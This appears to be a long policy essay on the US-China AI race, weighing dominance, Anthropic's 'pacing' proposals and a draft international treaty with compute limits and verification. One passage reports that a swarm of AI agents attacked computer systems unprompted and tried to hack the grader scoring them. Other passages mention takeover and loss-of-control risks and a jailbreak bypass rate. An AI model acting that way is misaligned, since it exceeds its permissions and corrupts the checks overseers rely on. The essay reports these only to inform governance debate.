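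At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump compared the warnings about AI to predictions that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026) points out in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the UN report Trump was referring to made no such prediction. In November he was still praising the "riches" that AI brings, despite growing local opposition, according to Porter (2026) in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. On 4 December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and predicted that whoever first achieves superiority in AI will win, according to Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

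The view has support beyond Trump's party. According to Lawfare, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has argued that losing ground to China in AI would also mean losing ground in the economy, the armed forces, science and education.

### The policies that follow

If speed decides the race, any rule that slows American companies helps China. Senator Ted Cruz has used this argument against European-style regulation, and a trade group used it to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Thierer supported such a ban in testimony to a House committee, citing two earlier acts of Congress that gave young industries room to grow. One stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on the internet, and the other, passed in 2004, kept regulators from hampering human spaceflight. But a failed rocket endangers relatively few people, so these are poor precedents for a technology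 that its supporters expect to decide the balance of power.

A second policy is to build data centres and power plants faster. Trump says the AI industry alone needs as much extra electricity as the whole country now uses, and takes credit for letting companies build their own power plants. In a poll from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Trump has told communities they will end up "backwards and poor" if they refuse data centres.

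The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* tries to answer the local complaints. It points to companies that generate their own power, recycle their cooling water and have agreed with the White House to protect other customers from higher bills. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on data centres. The Washington Times published a piece attacking the bill as a departure from "permissionless innovation", the practice of building first and correcting specific harms later.

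Holders of this view also want other countries to run on American technology. The White House (2025) made exports of American AI one of the Action Plan's main policies and assigned the work to the Commerce and State departments. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He believes China is ahead on the second. Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months, and Leavy expects China to gain great leverage over the developing countries that adopt its models. He may overstate this leverage, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Beijing would have more influence over countries that also depended on it for chips, updates or support.

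The last policy is to refuse international controls. Before Trump's UN speech, leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures, though neither the United States nor China signed, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* offers a more developed argument based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the treaty, four more have acquired them since, and most South Koreans now want them too. The article argues that American power did more than the treaty to limit the spread. But four new nuclear states in more than half a century could also count as a success for the treaty, depending on how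 many states would have built a bomb without it.

### Where the policies conflict

The sharpest conflict is over selling advanced chips to China. The sales help if America's goal is to have the largest ecosystem, because Nvidia takes business from Huawei, but they hurt if the goal is to reach superintelligence first, because the chips help China get there too. When the Trump administration loosened the rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and complained that America was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* counters that export controls also weaken America's market dominance, and that badly designed ones have often backfired.

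Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that much depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or will level off. The question is awkward for the administration because chip sales are easier to defend if superintelligence is far away, but the case for avoiding any delay is then weaker, since the moment at which one country wins everything is also far away. Rendall and colleagues see the conditional approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

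People who want America to keep its lead in AI models disagree about how strictly to limit chip sales to China. *Our AI Race with China* (Rosen, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, reports that Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that America should rigorously enforce its chip ban to avoid arming the enemy. Hashim, in *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, also thinks chips determine who is ahead, and accuses Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of denying what selling his best chips to China would do. But Hashim sees good arguments for selling China chips no better than Huawei's best, since these would add little to what China can already buy at home.

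Openness and secrecy also conflict. Leavy wants American companies to publish models that the whole world can adopt. Aschenbrenner wants to keep trained models and research secrets away from Chinese spies, but China could download any model that was published. A government could try to do both by publishing older models and guarding the newest, but it would have to decide for each model whether it was too valuable to publish.

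Light regulation is also hard to combine with treating AI as a strategic weapon. The Commission and Aschenbrenner both want the state to lead a national project, while Thierer wants government to stay out of the way. The Trump administration has done some of each. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in the summer of 2026 it moved from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of models that are good at hacking. Advocates of American dominance disagree even on international controls, because Aschenbrenner's plan includes a non-proliferation regime once the democracies are ahead.

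### Who profits from the race story

Critics point out that the race story is very useful to the companies that tell it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced its spread in *When the chips are down* (April 2026). One of them describes the findings in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which says the story spread through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, used an essay opposing AI safety regulation to warn that the "single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. An earlier critique, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that promoters of the story stand to gain from investment and permissive rules, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

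Supporters of dominance reasonably reply that a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Officials with no AI products to sell also believed it. Journalists who spoke privately to Biden's senior officials found that every conversation came back to keeping China from getting there first (*The three main doctrines* also quotes this account). This suggests that the officials were sincere, though it doesn't rule out that the companies had persuaded them.

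Commercial interests also differ between companies. Nvidia would earn more if Washington worried less about China. In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both asked for a slower pace, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", an explanation that mirrors the critics' own. Evidence about money is a good reason to distrust a company that cites China when it asks for a specific favour, such as an exemption from state law, but it can't establish whether China would pull ahead if America slowed down.

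### Whether dominance provokes China

A more serious objection is that a bid for dominance could create the rival it is meant to defeat. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* helps bring about the dangerous world it claims only to describe. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who found that states failed to eliminate major threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they treated those threats as matters of national defence. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it believes the American story.

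The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* extends the argument to Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. A belief that American companies were close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips could lead Beijing to move against the island. The essay also argues that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China, so containing China means giving up on them.

Supporters answer that China is competing without being provoked. Rosen describes Chinese models closing the gap with American ones, partly through what he calls the plundering of American technology. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* calls a moratorium a "gift to Beijing" and notes that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* complained about America's data centre boom the same week it celebrated China's own advances.

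This is decent evidence that China is working hard to build frontier AI and would welcome an American pause. It doesn't show what China would do if both countries could pause together, which is the kind of option the British railway memo of 1903 left out.

AEI's case against a moratorium concerns what enforcement would take. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) responded to the open letter that called for a six-month halt. It singled out a proposal from a prominent supporter of stronger measures, who wanted governments to be ready to bomb rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, and concluded that what most needed a pause was "dystopian AI thinking". Most supporters of a pause have never asked for airstrikes, so the example is extreme. Still, anyone who wants a moratorium has to explain what would happen to a country that broke it. If nothing would happen, a government that expects China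 to cheat has good reason to refuse.

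## The case for keeping a democratic lead and using it to slow down

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead of China also think that American companies are building AI too fast. They want democracies to deny China advanced chips, widen their lead, and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the best-known version of this view in a paper and three essays between May and November 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from several of the policies it recommends.

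### A lead of one to two years

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States has left gaps in its export controls, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese models are spreading through poorer countries. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to automate repression, which has so far depended on human enforcers, and to break into other countries' infrastructure.

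Anthropic's evidence is mostly about compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are nevertheless close behind because of smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. American law does not prevent this because it covers chip sales but not remote access.

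Anthropic says closing these gaps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but gives no calculation. One study it cites found that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The current ratio is about 7, according to Epoch AI's figures. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, the low end of Barnett's range, and that both countries learn the methods at the same time. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute would then take about 21 months to reach its rival's present ability, and one with an eleventh would take about 26. If methods improve tenfold a year, the delays are about 10 and 12 months. On these assumptions, the stricter controls add only two to five months. Any larger gain would have to come from stopping distillation, or from American companies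 using their extra compute to find better methods first, as Anthropic expects.

Anthropic thinks there is little time to act. AI already helps build better AI, so a company with more compute can pull further ahead. The paper predicts that people will remember 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure.

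The paper also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. It presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to prefer that American companies lead, but they don't show that a company with a bigger lead would be more careful.

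### From staying ahead to slowing down

The May paper recommends that Washington tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. These policies would widen the lead without slowing any American company. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added binding rules at home. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block an unsafe release. Abroad, democracies would form a coalition that shared chips among its members and withheld them from adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards. Amodei thinks the stakes are high because a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

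By September, Amodei wanted to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next models (Amodei, 2026). He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

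Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

### The three steps

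Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Outside specialists, such as those at the testing organisation METR, would get roughly the same access as a company's employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has begun working with evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power, so this step needs a law that requires every frontier company to admit them and specifies the consequences of a bad report.

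Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), they must first decide what to limit, such as a model's abilities or the share of computing power that goes into new systems, and then how to check compliance. The government would have to remove legal barriers. It would also have to bind any company that refused, because Leicht thinks a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. Antitrust law may be one of the barriers, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without one.

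*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law to support the first two steps. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would give the government power to block dangerous training and releases. It would also slow development by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones.

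In the last step, global coordination, the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments to the extent that they can verify compliance. Only governments can take this step, and they would need better inspection methods than they have now. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

### How much slowing the lead could pay for

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

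Suppose Chinese companies keep advancing at the current American pace. If American companies slow to a fraction *f* of that pace, they lose 1 − *f* months of their lead every month. A lead of *L* months therefore lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

| Starting lead | Lasts at half speed | Lasts at three-quarter speed | Total delay to American progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
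| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 24 months |

The total delay cannot exceed the lead, however companies spread it out. A lead of 6 to 12 months allows a delay of at most one year, the low end of what Amodei wants, and only if democracies give up the whole lead. If they kept three months in reserve, they could slow down by three to nine months. The 12 to 24 months in the May paper would cover Amodei's extra year or two, but that lead is a hope for 2028, and the swarm he fears could exist in 2027.

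A lead might last longer than these calculations suggest if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. The essay *America First* argues that slowing American companies would probably slow open models in other countries too. If Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters speed while American companies worked at half speed, a six-month lead would last 24 months and allow a year's delay. But the argument relies on one researcher's rough estimate of where Chinese developers' progress comes from.

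Anthropic has made a small start by delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. But research continues in the meantime, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too little.

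Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a larger effect from the 60-to-90-day waiting period. In his model, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A six-month lead could cover these delays, though with little left over. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

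### What the other laboratories did

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the list and reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had taken the opposite view two days earlier. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Still, Leicht observed three days after the essay that other companies had said little of substance about its ideas.

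Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Whether companies would spend a lead on safety

For a company deciding how careful to be, its lead over its closest rival matters more than the national lead over China. On Artificial Analysis's index in late October, Anthropic was 12 points ahead of the best Chinese model but only one point ahead of OpenAI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, and Anthropic's runner-up is American. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, a company with a domestic rival one month behind would have only one month to spare. Without a binding agreement among themselves, American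 companies could use up the whole national lead competing with one another.

Amodei has some evidence that a company can hold back anyway. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months for safety reasons, at a commercial cost. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the safety practices of a successful company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's record mixed and thinks the company also encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing itself.

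One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends staying in the race with a hypothetical. If a careful company has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and its rivals have 60%, it makes the world less safe by stopping alone. That's true if the percentages are right, but every company can believe it is the careful one. Another commenter asks whether the six-week delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders can't tell, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

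Anthropic also has a great deal of money at stake. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Despite his worries, Amodei did not delay the sale, which went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Trent thinks slowing the frontier would be a "moat" for the companies already there.

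Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, but other proposals would burden it. Waiting periods would slow its own research, and Amodei says that companies that comply with AI laws should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These proposals are better evidence of sincerity, although waiting periods that applied to everyone would also tend to keep the leader ahead.

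### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Amodei's limit on slowing makes sense only if falling behind China would be very bad. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it would be a grave danger. Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei gives too little evidence for the danger. He argues that the country with the best model may not have the best robots or the most factories, and that an army needs minerals, engineers and supply lines as well as software. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will stay under Beijing's control.

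The charge of contradiction is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misaligned AI, and that even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard's other point is stronger. Anthropic does treat the adoption of AI at home and its distribution abroad as separate contests from building the best model, but it doesn't estimate how many months' lead would bring military superiority. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions a related assumption in the May paper, that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China will also win at putting them to use.

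In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead. This is his answer to supporters of American dominance, who object that any slowdown helps Beijing. His position is harder to defend if the lead is closer to six months than twelve, because misjudging it by a few months could be enough to lose it. Lifland objects from the opposite side that a high degree of safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He would rather pause now and seek a deal with China.

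### Withholding chips while asking for cooperation

In Part 2, Amodei wants the United States to pursue safety cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, because a large lead gives it more influence. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this only in part. In the model, both sides are certain to pause if a catastrophe would do enough harm, and a clear lead lowers that threshold. Just below the threshold, however, the laggard races while the leader holds back.

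Like the critics of American dominance, Bauschard warns that a large lead could provoke China into acting before the lead became permanent. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that Amodei described his own position on China as "hawkish". China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering, though Singer thinks China's response could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

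Chip controls have not prevented all cooperation. In September 2026, Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents, and the United States kept export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei later praised the White House for its steps towards a hotline. But a hotline requires China to give up very little, whereas a joint slowdown that preserved the American lead would require it to accept second place. The H20 deal of 2025 suggests that Beijing will make concessions in return for chips. If Washington refuses to relax export controls, its negotiators will have to offer something else.

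## The case for agreeing limits with China, and how they could be checked

Amodei's plan works only if democracies can make AI safe before their lead runs out. Lifland thinks this will take far longer. If he is right, the United States and China will have to agree to limits, and each will need a way to check that the other is keeping to them.

### Why a lead may be too short

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. They want a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

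Their main reason is that researchers can't safely practise on a model capable of taking over. They can try a safety method on today's models, watch it fail and try again, because these models are too weak to take over. If the method failed on a model that could, they might not get another chance. It would have to work the first time, on a system much more capable than any they had tested it on.

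AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research, and there is some evidence that this could work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a project that gave Anthropic's models and two human researchers five to seven days each to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Scher and colleagues accept that such a plan might work if a very cautious developer ran it, but object that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems, or may not be trustworthy enough to work on them. One project is too little evidence to settle whether the plan would work, especially since researchers could measure progress on that problem and may not be able to on others.

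Rendall and colleagues add that racing is dangerous in three ways, whatever the size of the lead. First, a country that races may be overtaken, since at most one can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Second, a race could lead to war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an AI programme that looked harmless, but think one might if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly. Third, a race would push armed forces to automate more decisions, possibly including nuclear launches, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

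The last danger is loss of control. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone. This is the best of the three arguments for mutual limits, because even a government that expects to win the race has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. The risk of being overtaken could also persuade a government to speed up its own development.

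### Whether to pause before negotiating

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing the race, and look for ways to slow China down.

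Amodei rejects the first step because he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A complete pause could use up the American lead within months, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. The pause could succeed only if China responded quickly or if negotiators had prepared most of the terms beforehand.

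### What the draft agreement would ban

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that any country can join. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which must agree unanimously on anything new. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions.

The draft limits training by the number of calculations it uses:

| Calculations | Rule |
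|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the training compute that Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. DeepSeek-V3, a strong model when Scher and colleagues were writing, used about three times the limit. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better methods, and describe all their numbers as guesses that would need more study. Companies could keep running their existing models.

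Limits on training would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less computing power, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered computers, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and improvements to AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Medical diagnosis, climate modelling and other specific uses would remain unrestricted.

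American and Chinese officials would check the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. That may be true for the present method of building AI, but a new approach might need only a handful of people whom no government was watching.

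### Chips, inspectors and penalties

The rules on hardware would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility, though large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Each country would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

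Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan never joined the NPT either. It still declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and, they note, admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and it starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would not reveal what was in the building. Negotiators would need to remove this veto before either side could rely on the inspections.

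Penalties begin with extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These penalties give a clear answer to AEI's critics of a moratorium, who ask what would happen to a country that broke it. But the threat of force is much less credible if the United States or China breaks the agreement, because the other would have to attack a nuclear power.

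Scher and colleagues did not think governments were ready to sign this in 2025, so they propose building up to it. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks or hospitals. Their governments would then add secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before the full agreement took effect. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also proposed a modest start, with the two governments using their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

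### What a deal is for, and how it ends

A government is more likely to accept limits if it knows when they will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what conditions would make it unnecessary. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early.

Countries may sign an agreement for different reasons. One may fear extinction, another a loss of military balance and a third unemployment, so they would disagree about when the danger had passed. Finke judges possible exit conditions by four standards, in order of priority: how accurately they track the real risk, how much freedom they leave each state, how easily everyone can tell they have been met, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully.

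Each simple rule for when to end the limits has at least one weakness. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the wait preparing to race as soon as it arrived. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its opinion on a question this important. Scher and colleagues would wait for a safety field with years of proven success, agreement that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Companies with money at stake would push for lenient interpretations of all three conditions.

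Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation, founded at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing them. Governments would put off the hardest argument until they knew more, but they would have to sign without knowing what they would eventually need to prove to have the limits relaxed.

Finke disagrees most with Scher and colleagues about early withdrawal. He would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. He has in mind a signatory that sees an outsider catching up and needs time to respond. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. They acknowledge that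 this goes beyond what they found in past treaties. These terms would make leaving almost pointless, but a government that foresaw this might never join.

### How each side could check the other

A larger hidden cluster could do more harm but would be easier to find. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of the time needed to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations, and multiplies them by 100 for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

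| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Would satellites help find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Somewhat |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | No |

This is encouraging, because a cluster that can train a frontier-sized model quickly is large enough to see from space. But if better methods reduced the compute needed for a given ability tenfold, 1,000 chips would finish in four months the training that had taken them three years. At the low end of Barnett's range, that improvement takes about two years.

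Chips could be counted from the sales records that manufacturers and distributors already have, and there are few manufacturers to ask. No shared international register exists, though. The records would also miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have reached China that way. Chinese-made chips would be missing too unless Beijing shared its companies' records.

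**Satellites and power data.** Intelligence agencies can already use these to look for large data centres, which give off heat and need substations and transmission lines that are visible even in commercial satellite images. A state could hide a data centre inside a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit every plant of that kind. Clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer would be hard to pick out. Satellites also can't show whether a known data centre is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

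**Inspection of data centres.** No international inspectorate for AI exists, but the IAEA shows that one could work. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI inspectors could count chips, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. They would miss undeclared sites, and they might not recognise banned research if it looked like ordinary use of an existing model.

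**Mechanisms on the chips.** Modern AI chips have some security features, but none that could enforce a treaty against a determined state. Software updates could make chips report their location, but owners could refuse to install them. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study, expected better mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress by late 2025. In 2026, IFP was still recommending that the government and industry build prototypes and a first fully verifiable data centre. Even perfect mechanisms would not cover older chips that nobody had found and modified.

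*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. At the time, no audit went beyond the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A treaty between rivals would need that level, because each government would suspect the other of helping its companies to cheat.

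**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal secret work that satellites would miss, and the European Union already protects people who report breaches of its AI law. The draft would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing is likely to work best against large projects, because many people know the secret, and worst against small teams that believe in their work or in countries that would imprison a whistleblower's whole family.

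Together these methods would make a large secret project difficult, since a state would have to hide it from satellites, suppliers and its own staff at once. They are much less effective at detecting small clusters. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips, but they expect the smallest to take until the second year to register.

### What the companies' employees asked for

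In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that was mainly about this lack of tools. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. IFP breaks their argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously dangerous, and preparing to slow it down is a good response.

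IFP found support for the first claim. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and METR, in a simple forecast, predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The other two claims are harder to measure. IFP considers the dangers plausible enough to justify preparation, but notes that the letter gives no specific evidence for any of the claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies.

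Under IFP's own version, experts would identify which kinds of automated research were dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. Supporters of this approach and supporters of the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues could both have signed the letter, so the signatures are better evidence of support for verification research than for any particular limit.

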